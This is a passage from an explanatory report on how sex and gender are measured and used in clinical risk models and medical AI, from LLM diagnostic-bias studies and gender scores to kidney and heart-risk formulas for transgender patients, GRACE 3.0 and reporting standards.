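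*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of cases but older models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. Clinicians wrote 50 cases from 44 specialties in which sex should not have affected the initial diagnosis. The researchers gave each model a female and a male version of every case, asked ten times for the five most likely diagnoses for each version, and combined the answers into one list for each sex.

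At a medium setting for randomness, the women's and men's lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini. The two lists still typically shared about four of their five diagnoses. Some of the differences were probably random, because the lists became less alike as the researchers raised the randomness setting. The study did not compare two lists for patients of the same sex, which would have shown how much lists differ by chance.

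Leaving sex out of the text may not prevent a model from assuming the patient's sex. When Tsintsiper and colleagues removed it and asked four language models to choose male or female, all four labelled every psychiatry and rheumatology patient female and every cardiology patient male. When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o mini always did, but DeepSeek did in only 58% of cases. These forced guesses do not prove that a model makes the same assumption when it diagnoses a patient.

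Asking a language model whether sex matters in a particular case is not a reliable safeguard. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 117 cases from a medical journal's quiz, telling each to answer as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender. In more than 90% of cases, the models' diagnoses were either right in all three roles or wrong in all three. But when asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis, only GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in all three roles in more than 90% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 81%, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 59%.

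These studies measured the models' answers, not what happened to patients who relied on them. Developers also replace their models often, and Wong chose cheaper versions that companies might use in symptom checkers, so newer or more capable models could behave differently. A hospital that wants to use a model would have to repeat the test on the version it plans to install, and clinicians would have to judge which answer is right when the two differ.

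## What is lost when gender is not measured?

A model that receives only the M/F field cannot distinguish a woman who supports a household from one who has given up work to care for a parent. Researchers have tried to capture such differences with gender scores, but there is little evidence so far that these improve predictions. Among young heart patients, a more feminine score was associated with a higher risk of a second attack. A larger Swiss study found that sex was linked to many diseases and gender to hardly any. The problem is clearer for transgender patients, whose estimated kidney function can change by a third depending on which sex is entered in a standard formula. Intersex and nonbinary patients rarely appear in this research.

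### What the M/F field leaves out

Caregiving, income, work and identity all vary among women and among men, but a model can learn only the average differences between women and men from the M/F field.

Suppose that caring for a sick relative raises the risk of a disease from 5% to 10%, and that 40% of women and 20% of men do it. The average risk is then 7% for women and 6% for men, and a model with sex as an input will predict those figures. It will underestimate the risk by 3 percentage points for female carers and 4 for male carers. If the developers asked about caring directly, the model could predict everyone's risk correctly without using sex as an input.

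Hospital data seldom allow researchers to measure gender. Schindler, Beelich and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability of Existing Gender Scores for German Clinical Research Data*, checked the core data set that Germany's 38 university hospitals are developing to share patient records for research. The data set contained none of the variables that gender scores use, although the hospitals record some of them in routine care.

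### How a gender score works

The best-known score comes from GENESIS-PRAXY, a study of people aged 18 to 55 who were in hospital with acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina). Nearly all of its 26 centres were in Canada. *A composite measure of gender and its association with risk factors* (2015) and Pelletier, Khan and colleagues (2016), in *Sex Versus Gender-Related Characteristics*, describe how the researchers built it:

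1. **Questionnaire.** Patients reported whether they were the main earner in their household, how many hours of housework they did, how responsible they were for any children living with them, and how stressed they felt at home. They also completed the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a personality questionnaire from 1974 that gives separate scores for masculinity and femininity.
2. **Selection.** The researchers began with 26 variables. They used principal component analysis, which finds groups of variables that tend to rise and fall together, to reduce these to 17.
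3. **Weighting.** They then fitted a model that predicted each patient's sex from the 17 variables. Seven of them helped: being the main earner, personal income, hours of housework, main responsibility for housework, stress at home, and the two Bem scores.
4. **Score.** The model's output is the gender score. It runs from 0 to 100 and is the estimated probability that a person with those answers is a woman.

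Half of the women had a masculine or intermediate score, and 16% of the men had a feminine one. Pelletier and colleagues then followed 909 patients for a year. The table divides them into thirds by score.

| Third of patients | Average score | Women | Men | Significant anxiety | Another acute coronary syndrome within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 3 | 6 | 294 | 31% | 2% |
| Middle | 19 | 60 | 240 | 41% | 2% |
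| Highest scores | 68 | 207 | 102 | 54% | 5% |

Women and men had second attacks at the same rate, so the M/F field alone would have been almost useless for predicting them. After adjustment for sex, age, previous heart disease and other risk factors, a patient with a score of 100 had 4.5 times the risk of a patient with a score of 0. Few patients are at those extremes. The same result implies that a patient with the average score of the highest third had about 2.7 times the risk of a patient with the average score of the lowest third.

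This is weak evidence, because only 35 patients had a second attack. The confidence interval ran from 1.05 to 19.27, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Gender was not significantly linked with a broader outcome that also included cardiac deaths and procedures to reopen or bypass arteries. The link with second attacks was also no longer statistically significant once Pelletier and colleagues took anxiety into account. They suggest that the demands of housework, childcare and paid work may raise anxiety, which harms the heart. If so, a model might do as well with a direct question about anxiety. The study did not test whether adding the gender score made predictions more accurate.

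In *Health-Related Quality of Life in Premature Acute Coronary Syndrome*, Leung Yinko, Pelletier and colleagues (2014) also found that gender seemed to matter more than sex for these patients' long-term quality of life.

### Newer scores in larger groups

Many researchers have since built their own gender scores. Ballering, Olde Hartman and Rosmalen (2024), in *Gender scores in epidemiological research*, found 26, most of them from 2015 or later and all from Europe or North America. The largest data set covered 729,132 people. *A machine-learning based bio-psycho-social model* calculates such a score for heart patients, which is unusual in machine-learning research.

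*Construction of a femininity score in the UK Biobank* reports a score for 315,937 people. Among 3,059 of them who later had a first heart attack, men with more feminine scores were more likely to have been diagnosed with angina beforehand, but women showed no such link. The M/F field could not have shown this difference among men, but it is uncertain how to interpret the difference. Men with more feminine scores may have had more angina, or they may have been more willing to see a doctor about it. The score also includes depression and neuroticism, so it may partly measure mental health.

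The most recent large test is less favourable to gender scores. In *Decoding sex and gender effects on health*, Gebhard, Gysi and colleagues (2026) built a seven-item gender score from the answers of Swiss adults who had had COVID-19, and checked it in a separate group of dental patients, 3,027 people in all. They then compared how sex and gender were linked to 13 kinds of disease. After adjustment for age and gender, women had lower odds than men of diabetes, high blood pressure, coronary disease and stroke, and higher odds of immune, lung and bone disease.

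Gender was independently associated only with diabetes. People in the most feminine third had 1.73 times the odds of diabetes of those in the middle third, although being female was associated with much lower odds. Gebhard and colleagues made 26 such comparisons for gender, two for each kind of disease, and about one would be expected to be statistically significant by chance. They accept that chance may explain part of the result. They also measured gender and disease at the same time, so diabetes could have affected people's income or stress at home instead of the other way round.

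Some individual questions may be more useful than the combined score. Stress at home was associated with diabetes, obesity and psychiatric illness. In earlier research on the same Swiss group, individual questions predicted long-term symptoms after COVID-19 better than the score did.

### Do these scores measure gender?

A common objection to scores built by predicting sex is that they treat any difference between women and men in the data as gender. Ballering and colleagues list a Canadian score that uses 281 diagnostic codes. According to Schindler and colleagues, the codes that most strongly indicate a man include falls from scaffolding and several kinds of motorcycle accident. These may well reflect men's jobs and habits, but a score built this way could equally reflect a biological difference.

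A gender score that predicted sex perfectly would be no more informative than the M/F field. *A step-by-step and data-driven guide to index gender in psychiatry* reports that the GENESIS-PRAXY score predicted sex with 90% accuracy. Any information this score adds beyond sex must come from how far people's answers differ from those typical of their sex.

The scores can preserve old stereotypes too. The Bem inventory counts "childlike" and "gullible" as feminine. Nielsen, Stefanick and colleagues point out in *Gender-related variables for health research* (2021) that the inventory's developers relied mainly on white, well-off American students. Newer scores can also go out of date. In one Dutch score, having more education than one's partner counts as masculine, although women in the Netherlands overtook men in higher education in the early 2000s. A single scale from masculine to feminine also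 gives the same middling score to someone with many traits of both kinds and someone with few of either.

Defenders reply that the weights come from the data, so researchers can recalculate them for each country and generation. "Feminine" then means only what is typical of women in that group. Ballering and colleagues add that scores vary widely within each sex and that statistical models can separate the scores' effects from those of sex. *Integrating gender medicine into modern healthcare* argues that using a single number preserves statistical power, which matters in a study that recorded only 35 second attacks.

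The first reply is only partly convincing, because new weights do not update an old questionnaire. The second shows that the scores contain something other than sex, but that could be anxiety or depression rather than gender. The argument about statistical power is reasonable for small studies but much weaker for the large data sets developers usually use to train models.

Nielsen and colleagues, including Louise Pilote, a senior researcher on GENESIS-PRAXY, propose measuring seven things separately, without labelling any of them masculine or feminine: caregiver strain, work strain, independence, risk-taking, emotional intelligence, social support and discrimination. Measuring them separately seems better for prediction, because a developer can see which answers help and drop the rest. Ballering and colleagues also see the scores as a stopgap for studies that never asked about gender. None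 of these scores records a person's gender identity, which researchers have to ask about directly.

### Mismatched labels in clinical calculators

Deb and colleagues also counted how often clinical calculators confuse sex with gender. Of MDCalc's 821 tools, 84 ask for sex or gender, and the table shows how those 84 label the question and its answers.

| Label on the tool | Answers "male" and "female" | Answers "man" and "woman" |
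|---|---|---|
| Sex | 68 | 1 |
| Gender | 15 | 0 |

Deb and colleagues counted 16 tools as mismatched. Fifteen ask for gender but offer the categories of sex, including calculators for the risk of diabetes, survival with heart failure and the chance of undiagnosed HIV. The other, a Canadian tool for the risk of bone fractures, asks for sex but offers the categories of gender. They judged that 28 of the 84 tools could have a high impact on patients and 43 a medium one, based on factors such as how widely doctors use them and whether lives are at stake.

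The confusion often begins in the original research. Of the 70 tools whose original studies explicitly mentioned sex or gender, 18 had a mismatch in the study. Nine of those 18 also had a mismatch on the website, which seems to have been copied from the study.

Deb and colleagues infer that mismatched labels could lead to wrong entries, particularly for transgender or nonbinary patients. They did not test whether the labels change a tool's results, a doctor's decision or a patient's health. For most patients they can't, because the answer is the same whether the label says "sex" or "gender". Replacing the word "gender" with "sex" would remove 15 of the 16 mismatches, but a doctor would still not know what to enter for a transgender woman who has taken estrogen for ten years.

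### Kidney function in a transgender man

Transgender people have a gender identity that differs from the sex assigned to them at birth. Some take hormones that change the characteristics for which a model uses sex as a proxy. For example, doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, and the formula uses sex to correct for the same difference in muscle mass that put women at a disadvantage in the liver score. Testosterone builds muscle, so it can raise creatinine without any change in the kidneys.

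*Association between sleep duration and quality with rapid kidney function decline* gives an older version of the standard formula, known as CKD-EPI. Without its term for race, which a 2021 revision removed, the two settings are:

Female: 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018

Male: 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age

(These apply when creatinine is above 0.7 mg/dL for the female setting and 0.9 for the male one. Below those levels the exponent changes.)

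A hypothetical transgender man of 30 has a creatinine of 0.85 mg/dL before he starts testosterone, and the female setting estimates his kidney filtration rate at 92 mL per minute. A year later his creatinine is 1.00, matching the average increase of 0.15 that *Understanding the Role of Sex Hormones in Cardiovascular Kidney Metabolic Syndrome* reports.

| Setting after a year | Calculation | Estimated kidney function |
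|---|---|---|
| Female | 141 × 0.650 × 0.810 × 1.018 | 76 |
| Male | 141 × 0.880 × 0.810 | 101 |
| Average of the two | (76 + 101) ÷ 2 | 88 |

With the female setting, his kidney function appears to have fallen by 18%, while switching to the male setting makes it appear to have improved. If his kidneys have not changed, neither estimate is right, and the average of the two comes closest. With a creatinine of 1.3, the two settings would give 55 and 73. An estimate of 60 to 89 counts as mildly reduced, so only the female setting would put him below that range. *Gender Reassignment and the Role of the Laboratory* notes that such estimates can affect whether a patient receives a contrast agent for a scan or qualifies for a kidney transplant.

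Real patients show a similar fall. *Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function* (Tienforti, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 20 studies. In the three that estimated kidney function, the average estimate on the female setting fell by 17 mL per minute over a year. Urea nitrogen, another waste product that the kidneys remove, did not change significantly, and the studies reported no harm to patients' kidneys. Tienforti and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to muscle. The patients were mostly young and healthy, so these findings are less reassuring for someone who already has kidney disease.

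Nobody has validated a formula for transgender patients. Some researchers recommend averaging the male and female settings. Others recommend using the setting that matches a patient's gender identity once the patient has taken hormones for more than six months. The evidence for this second approach is stronger for transgender men than for transgender women.

A different blood test may avoid much of the problem. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that sex did not seem to affect formulas that combine creatinine with cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle. It suggests that these formulas may suit transgender patients but calls for more research. However, *Embracing sex-specific differences in engineered kidney models for enhanced biological understanding* cites a study in which hormone therapy shifted estimates based on cystatin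 C by 6 or 7 mL per minute. A more direct option is to measure how much creatinine a patient passes in urine over 24 hours.

### Heart risk in transgender women

The sex entered in a heart-risk calculator also affects who is offered a statin. In *Effects of Race and Gender Classifications on Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, Poteat, Lett and colleagues (2023) ran the American calculator for 78 Black transgender women with HIV, using three ways of filling in the sex field.

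| Sex entered | Average ten-year risk | Above the 7.5% threshold for a statin |
|---|---|---|
| Male for everyone (sex assigned at birth) | 6.6% | 24 (31%) |
| Female for everyone (gender identity) | 4.4% | 16 (21%) |
| Female only for those taking hormones | 5.1% | 18 (23%) |

Eight of the 78 women would receive a statin recommendation with the male setting but not the female one. Poteat and colleagues did not track which women later had a heart attack or stroke, so the study can't show which setting is most accurate. *Cardiovascular disease risk among transgender women living with HIV*, an earlier study, compared the same three options because no guideline specified which to use.

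Both settings could be wrong. *Tailoring cardiovascular risk prediction to females* cites a meta-analysis in which transgender women had about 1.3 times the stroke risk of cisgender men (men whose gender identity matches their sex assigned at birth), and transgender men had about 1.3 times the risk of cisgender women. The margins of error extended to no difference, and the meta-analysis found no clear link with heart attacks. But if the higher stroke risk is real, even the male setting would underestimate it for transgender women.

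### Intersex and nonbinary patients

Intersex people have chromosomes, hormones or anatomy that do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. Nonbinary people do not identify solely as men or women. Cirillo and colleagues noted in 2020 that few health studies dealt with either group, and researchers often have too few participants from these groups to analyse. The study of transgender women with HIV left out its one intersex participant and 14 transgender men because their numbers were too small. Gebhard and colleagues also say that their gender score cannot represent people who are gender-fluid or have no gender.

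A model that receives only "M" could misjudge an intersex patient's risk. For example, it would assign a man with Klinefelter's syndrome the low risk of autoimmune disease typical of men, despite his second X chromosome.

Adding a third option to the field would not necessarily help. Deb and colleagues warn that it could make predictions less certain if the training data contain few people in that category. Intersex conditions also differ from one another, and the label "nonbinary" gives no information about a patient's muscle mass, hormones or organs. Measuring these directly would probably be more useful for a kidney or heart estimate.

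### Gender in US federal health data

For some years, US policy encouraged collecting data on gender identity. From 2016, federally funded health centres had to report it, according to Deb and colleagues, and in 2018 the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid required certified record systems to be able to store it.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump reversed this direction with an executive order. It required federal agencies to use the term "sex" instead of "gender", to offer only "male" and "female" on forms that ask for sex, and to stop asking for gender identity. The stated reasons are that sex is a fixed biological fact and that gender identity is subjective and cannot replace it.

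Researchers who study gender also want to keep sex and gender separate, but they want to record both. Without data on gender identity, developers cannot check whether a model works for transgender patients. Renaming an existing column "sex" also causes a problem if people were asked about their gender, because a developer who later trains a model on the file may have no way of knowing what the question was.

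## How can data sets and models be designed to account for sex and gender?

Developers can account for sex and gender at every stage of a project, but the early stages matter most. No modelling method can recover a cause that nobody recorded, or show how well a model works for women when the test data contain only ten women with the disease. No single model design is always best. Separate models for women and men suit very large data sets but can fail badly in small ones. The most developed example is GRACE 3.0, a pair of models for heart patients, which moved about one in ten patients to a different risk group. It is still unknown whether that improves their health.

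### What to record

A field labelled "sex" is often ambiguous. The National Academies' 2022 report recommends asking people separately what sex they were assigned at birth and what their current gender is. This makes clear what each field means and lets developers check a model's performance in transgender patients. The answers don't show a patient's hormone levels. They also don't measure social aspects of gender, such as caring for relatives, which require separate questions.

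The extra question adds little burden, but mistakes matter when a group is small. Suppose 100,000 patients answer, 500 of them are transgender, and 0.5% of the others tick the wrong box on one question. Those mistakes add about 500 people to the apparent transgender group, so about half of that group is misclassified. Asking people to confirm their answers when the two differ would remove most of these errors. The argument for two questions is that they make the data clearer, but there is little evidence so far that they make predictions more accurate.

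Where sex stands in for another variable, developers can try to record that variable instead. Kidney function is one example. Kok and colleagues tested five types of model for heart failure in UK Biobank, and cystatin C was among the 15 strongest predictors in all five, for both women and men. Creatinine, which depends more on muscle, was among the top 15 in only one type of model, and only for men.

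The evidence on reproductive history is less clear. *Women's Cardiovascular Disease and Stroke Risk Stratification* (Tiwari, Shrimankar and colleagues, 2026) reviews factors that standard heart-risk calculators tend to leave out, including diabetes in pregnancy and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Long-term studies support pre-eclampsia as a predictor of later heart disease. The number of births is harder to interpret. Risk is lowest in women with two births and higher in those with none or more than five, but family size may partly reflect income and way of life, so it could be a proxy too.

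Tiwari and colleagues also note that few AI studies report how well their models work in women alone, so it is uncertain how much these factors would improve predictions. The UK Biobank models offer a partial test, because the women's data included factors specific to women. Only one of those factors, age at first period, ranked in the top 15, and it did so in only one of the five types of model. A factor outside the top 15 can still be useful, and the result might differ for another disease or for younger women.

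New measurements also have practical drawbacks. Blood tests cost money, hormone levels change over time, and a hospital can't use a model that requires data it doesn't collect.

### How many women and men to include

Sensitivity depends only on the people who have the disease, or who go on to have the event that the model predicts. A test set of 1,000 women is therefore small if only ten of them have a heart attack. The 95% margin of error for a measured sensitivity is approximately:

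margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true sensitivity and n is the number of events in the group. If p is 64%, the margin is 0.94 ÷ √n.

| Events in the group | Margin of error | Where the measured sensitivity would usually fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 points | 34% to 94% |
| 34 | ±16 points | 48% to 80% |
| 100 | ±9 points | 55% to 73% |
| 354 | ±5 points | 59% to 69% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many events. The formula is only rough for ten events, but the margin is very wide by any method. The smaller numbers are realistic, since 34 women died in Straw and colleagues' heart-failure data, about ten of them in each test set.

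Comparing sensitivity between women and men is even harder because both estimates are uncertain. With 354 events in each sex and similar sensitivity in both, the margin of error for the difference is about ±7 percentage points.

When events are rare, reaching these numbers requires very large studies. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk using machine-learning methods. Sex-specific differences* (Castel-Feced, Aguilar-Palacio and colleagues, 2025) covered 52,393 people in the Spanish region of Aragon who had high blood pressure, high cholesterol or diabetes. Over three years, 299 women and 282 men had a heart attack or stroke. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing, which would contain about 60 of the women's events and 56 of the men's. One model detected 72% of events in women and 62% in men, but the margin of error for that ten-point difference is about ±17 points. At the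 same event rate, a test set with 354 events in women would need about 35,500 women, more than the 30,010 in the entire study.

A recruitment target for the share of women can therefore mislead. Women made up 57% of the Aragon participants, but there were too few events to measure sensitivity precisely. Women made up only 36% of the UK registry used for GRACE 3.0, which Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues (2022) describe in *Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score*. But 8,113 of those women died in hospital, which provides ample data for both training and testing.

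A better target is a minimum number of events in each sex. Researchers can reach it by recruiting more patients, following them for longer or combining records from several hospitals. The share of women still matters when it is very low, as the chest X-ray experiments showed when one sex supplied only a quarter of the images. Synthetic patients are no substitute, because they add no information about real women.

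### Four ways to use sex in a model

Once the data are ready, a developer can use sex in four main ways.

| Choice | What it can repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sex as an input | A constant difference in risk between women and men whose other data are the same | A simple formula still assumes that every other input has the same effect in both sexes |
| Interaction terms | Particular inputs that have different effects in women and men | The developer has to choose the inputs, and each extra term needs more data |
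| Separate models | Any difference in how the inputs relate to the outcome | Each model learns from only part of the data |
| Separate thresholds | A difference in the balance of benefit and harm from treatment | Inaccurate predicted risks stay inaccurate, and patients with the same risk get different care |

The ways of including sex in a model differ in how many numbers must be estimated. A standard regression formula with eight inputs has nine, one for each input and a starting value. Adding sex makes ten. Adding an interaction between sex and every other input makes 18, which gives the same predictions as two separate formulas with nine numbers each. The choice depends on how many differences between women and men can be estimated reliably from the data. Models built from decision trees can find interactions without having them specified, so including sex as an ordinary input may be enough.

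Separate models for women and men need a lot of data. Suppose, for example, that a fast heart rate adds 4 points to a woman's risk and 2 points to a man's. With equal numbers of women and men, a pooled model without interactions tends towards an estimate of 3 points, so it is off by 1 point for each sex, however much data it has. Separate models avoid that error, but each has half the data, so errors due to chance are √2 times as large.

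| Data set | Chance error, pooled | Chance error, separate | Total error, pooled | Total error, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 16 times as large | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |

The pooled model's total error combines its fixed error of 1 point with its chance error of 2 points, giving √(1² + 2²) = 2.2. The pooled model is better in the small data set, but the separate models are better in the large one. In general, separate estimates are more accurate when the true difference between the sexes is larger than the typical chance error in measuring that difference.

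Published models fit this pattern, though few studies compare the options directly. The clearest example is the women's model for post-traumatic stress disorder, which missed nearly every case in external data.

The Aragon study may show a milder form of the same problem. Castel-Feced and colleagues set out to compare joint with separate models but report results only for the separate ones. For women, a model that used age, diagnoses and how regularly patients took their medication had an AUC of 0.79. Adding blood tests and blood pressure lowered it to 0.77 with one method and 0.74 with another. Extra information should not make predictions worse when there are enough data, but the women's training set contained only about 240 events. The men's AUC barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.70. The women's drop could also be due to chance, because the test data contained so few events.

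The UK Biobank heart-failure models were based on far more events, 2,894 in women and 4,213 in men. On held-out test data, the C-statistic ranged by model type from 0.80 to 0.82 for women and from 0.78 to 0.80 for men. Cutting the inputs for women from 437 to 18 did not worsen performance. Traditional regression ranked patients as well as machine learning did and was better calibrated overall. Separate models for women and men therefore don't have to be complicated.

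The differences between the women's and men's models still need careful interpretation. HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was a leading predictor in four of the five types of model for men and in none for women. But a diagnosis of diabetes, which carries some of the same information, was a leading predictor in one of the women's models.

### A worked case: GRACE 3.0

The GRACE score estimates the chance that a patient will die in hospital after an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina) without ST elevation, a change seen on an ECG. This type accounts for about three-quarters of acute coronary syndromes in women. If the estimate is above 3%, guidelines recommend an early angiogram so that doctors can find and reopen blocked arteries quickly.

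The older version, GRACE 2.0, uses eight inputs: age, heart rate, blood pressure, creatinine, signs of heart failure, cardiac arrest, an ECG change and raised troponin. It does not use sex, and its developers worked mostly with data from men.

Wenzl and colleagues tested the score on 420,781 patients in the UK and Switzerland. Its AUC was 0.86 in men and 0.82 in women. The score underestimated the risk of death more in women than in men, which put some high-risk women in the lower-risk group.

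Creatinine was probably part of the reason, as it was with the liver score. In the UK data, women's typical creatinine level was lower than men's (0.9 against 1.1 mg/dL), but their estimated kidney function was worse (62 against 73 mL per minute). A higher proportion of women than men died in hospital (5.8% against 3.9%), but that difference disappeared after adjustment for patients' characteristics on arrival. This suggests the main problem was how the score weighted women's other data, and adding a single term for sex might not fix that.

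To build GRACE 3.0, the researchers kept the same eight inputs and added the older score's estimate as a ninth. They trained separate models for women and men on 309,083 patients from England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Their method, XGBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. They used another 77,508 UK patients both to adjust the models' settings and to test them, so the 20,727 Swiss patients provide a fairer test. In the Swiss group, the AUC was 0.91 in men and 0.87 in women. Predictions were better than the older score's for both sexes, but the AUC was still 0.04 lower in women.

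The table shows how many patients changed risk group when the new score replaced the old one.

| Patients | Moved up to high risk | Moved down to lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK women | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| UK men | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Swiss women | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Swiss men | 2.2% | 7.2% |

For every 1,000 women in the UK test data, 79 moved into the high-risk group and 27 moved out, a net gain of 52. In Switzerland, the two movements nearly cancelled out for women, and the score mainly moved men down. The death rate in the lower-risk group did not rise for either sex, which suggests that the score did not move patients down by mistake.

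It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from separating the sexes. GRACE 3.0 also had newer data, a more flexible method and a narrower group of patients than the older score, and the main results include no pooled model with sex as an input. Several of the same researchers later built a model to predict death within a year that simply takes sex as one of nine inputs (Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues, 2025, *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome*).

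That study also tested the in-hospital models on 209,009 patients in seven European countries. The overall AUC was 0.90, only 0.02 higher than the older score's, with similar gains in women and men. Even in a study this large, too few patients died in hospital to assess the models separately for women in Spain or for either sex in Denmark, according to its supplement, *Extension and validation of the GRACE score*.

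Better risk estimates help patients only if the high-risk group benefits more from early treatment, which is in doubt. Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues cite combined trial data in which the benefit did not depend on whether a patient was above the current threshold. A woman whom GRACE 3.0 moves into the high-risk group may therefore get an earlier angiogram and be no better off.

They propose predicting the benefit of early treatment instead. Using data from a Danish trial that randomly assigned patients to an early or later angiogram, they trained a model on 1,111 patients and tested it on 1,036 from other hospitals. Among patients with a high predicted benefit, early treatment reduced the rate of death, further heart attacks and certain hospital admissions by 40%. Other patients had no measurable benefit. Those with a high predicted benefit were more likely to be women, and tended to be younger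 with lower creatinine. Younger age and lower creatinine both reduce a patient's GRACE score, so ranking by risk could delay treatment for some of the patients who benefit most from having it early. This was a later analysis of a single trial, and the model ranked patients by benefit only a little better than chance, so the researchers want a new trial before doctors use the model.

### Deciding whether and how to use sex

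A developer can work through four questions in order.

1. Is there a plausible difference? Look outside the data set for evidence that women and men with the same inputs have different risks, or that an input such as creatinine means something different in each sex. Check whether doctors under-diagnose the disease in one sex, since a model that uses sex would then copy their mistakes. If there is no plausible difference, leave sex out of the inputs but still report performance by sex.
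2. Can its cause be measured? If so, add the measurement and see whether sex still improves the predictions. Keep sex if it does, or if the hospitals that will use the model don't record the measurement.
3. Does each group gain? Start with sex as an input, then try interactions, and use separate models only if they do better on patients from other hospitals. Compare every version with a model that doesn't use sex, separately for women and men, and count the events in each group before trusting a difference.
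4. Does the decision change? Count how many women and men cross the treatment threshold, and in which direction. If almost nobody does, the simpler model is probably good enough. If many do, find out whether treatment helps the patients who crossed, ideally in a randomised trial.

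## What do reporting standards and regulators ask for?

Reporting standards ask researchers to describe who was in their data and to give results for different groups, but they are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them. Papers in journals that endorse such standards are hardly better at reporting this information than papers in other journals. A Canadian funder saw a much larger change after it required applicants to explain in writing why they had left sex out. In the United States, the main guidance on AI devices came out as a non-binding draft, and the European Union's requirements for medical AI have not taken effect. Some rules also give extra scrutiny to tools that use sex. This could encourage developers to drop it, but there seems to be no evidence on whether this happens.

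### SAGER: sex and gender in any study

A committee of the European Association of Science Editors (EASE) wrote the Sex and Gender Equity in Research (SAGER) guidelines, which cover all research on people, animals or their cells. *Sex and Gender Equity in Research* (Heidari, Babor and colleagues, 2016) sets out what each part of a paper should contain.

| Part of the paper | What SAGER asks for |
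|---|---|
| Title and abstract | The sex of the participants, if the study covered only one |
| Introduction | Whether earlier research gives reason to expect a difference |
| Methods | How the design took sex and gender into account, how the researchers determined participants' sex, and why they excluded anyone |
| Results | Data by sex and gender where appropriate, and any analysis by sex whether or not it found a difference |
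| Discussion | What sex and gender mean for the findings, or the reason for not analysing them |

The words "where appropriate" leave much of this to the researchers' judgement. SAGER also warns them against analysing gender after the fact in a study too small to support a conclusion. But it asks them to publish the raw data by sex in every case so that others can combine several studies, which is a sensible way to deal with small samples.

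The SAGER guidelines were not written for prediction models and do not mention measures such as sensitivity or calibration. A developer could report how many women and men had a disease without reporting how many of each the model missed. Heidari and colleagues also acknowledge that the guidelines make no explicit recommendations about transgender and other gender-diverse people.

### TRIPOD+AI: prediction models

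TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model, whether a simple formula or a neural network. It replaced a 2015 version (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). Eight of the items deal explicitly with demographic groups or fairness.

| Item | What the paper should report |
|---|---|
| 3c | Known health inequalities between groups |
| 7 | Whether the researchers prepared and checked the data in the same way for each group |
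| 8a | Whether they assessed the outcome in the same way for each group |
| 12f | Any adjustment of the model for a particular group |
| 14 | Any steps to make the model fairer, and the reasons for them |
| 20b | Who the participants were, and how key groups differed |
| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups |
| 25 | What the results mean, including for fairness |

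Item 23a comes closest to requiring sex-disaggregated evaluation, and item 8a could expose a biased label, such as "received an opioid" for severe pain.

However, sex and gender do not appear in the checklist itself, only in the glossary, which lists "sex/gender" among the attributes a fair model does not discriminate by. Researchers decide which subgroups are "key", so a paper could arguably satisfy item 23a by reporting results by age and ethnicity but not by sex. Item 14 covers any steps researchers took, so those who took none have little to report. The checklist for abstracts has no item for results by group, although many doctors read only the abstract.

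These gaps exist partly because the checklist is meant to set a minimum for describing a study, not to guide how developers build or test a model. A paper can follow every item and still describe a model that works badly for women.

### STANDING Together: data sets

The STANDING Together recommendations go furthest on sex. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Eighteen are for people who create data sets, and 11 are for people who use data sets to build or test medical AI.

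Dataset creators should describe which groups the data contain and which are missing. They should explain how they recorded each attribute, including whether patients reported it themselves, whether anyone later recoded it, and how many entries are "unknown" or "other". This would clear up much of the confusion over what an M/F field means. If attributes such as sex or gender are absent, creators should explain why. If details such as sexual orientation could identify or endanger people, however, they should publish only group totals. They should also point out labels at high risk of bias.

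Developers who use the data should then do the following:

- **Choose groups in advance.** They identify groups that the model might serve badly, using earlier research, clinical experts and patients.
- **Disclose how they used each attribute.** This includes attributes that enter the model indirectly through a proxy. Alderman and colleagues give sex in a stroke-risk model as an example of direct use.
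- **Report performance for each group.** The results should include the uncertainty, or an explanation if there are no data for a group.
- **Look for unexpected gaps.** They also test other groups, including combinations such as young women.
- **Explain any correction.** If they set different thresholds for different groups, they give the reasons, method and results.

Alderman and colleagues take no position on methods that adjust a model to make it fairer, because researchers still disagree about whether these methods are valid. Their recommendations are voluntary, though a funder or regulator could make them compulsory. Developers who can't meet a recommendation should say so and treat the gap as a possible source of harm.

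### Does endorsing a standard change practice?

Three reviews measured how well medical papers follow guidance on sex and gender. None of them focused on machine learning.

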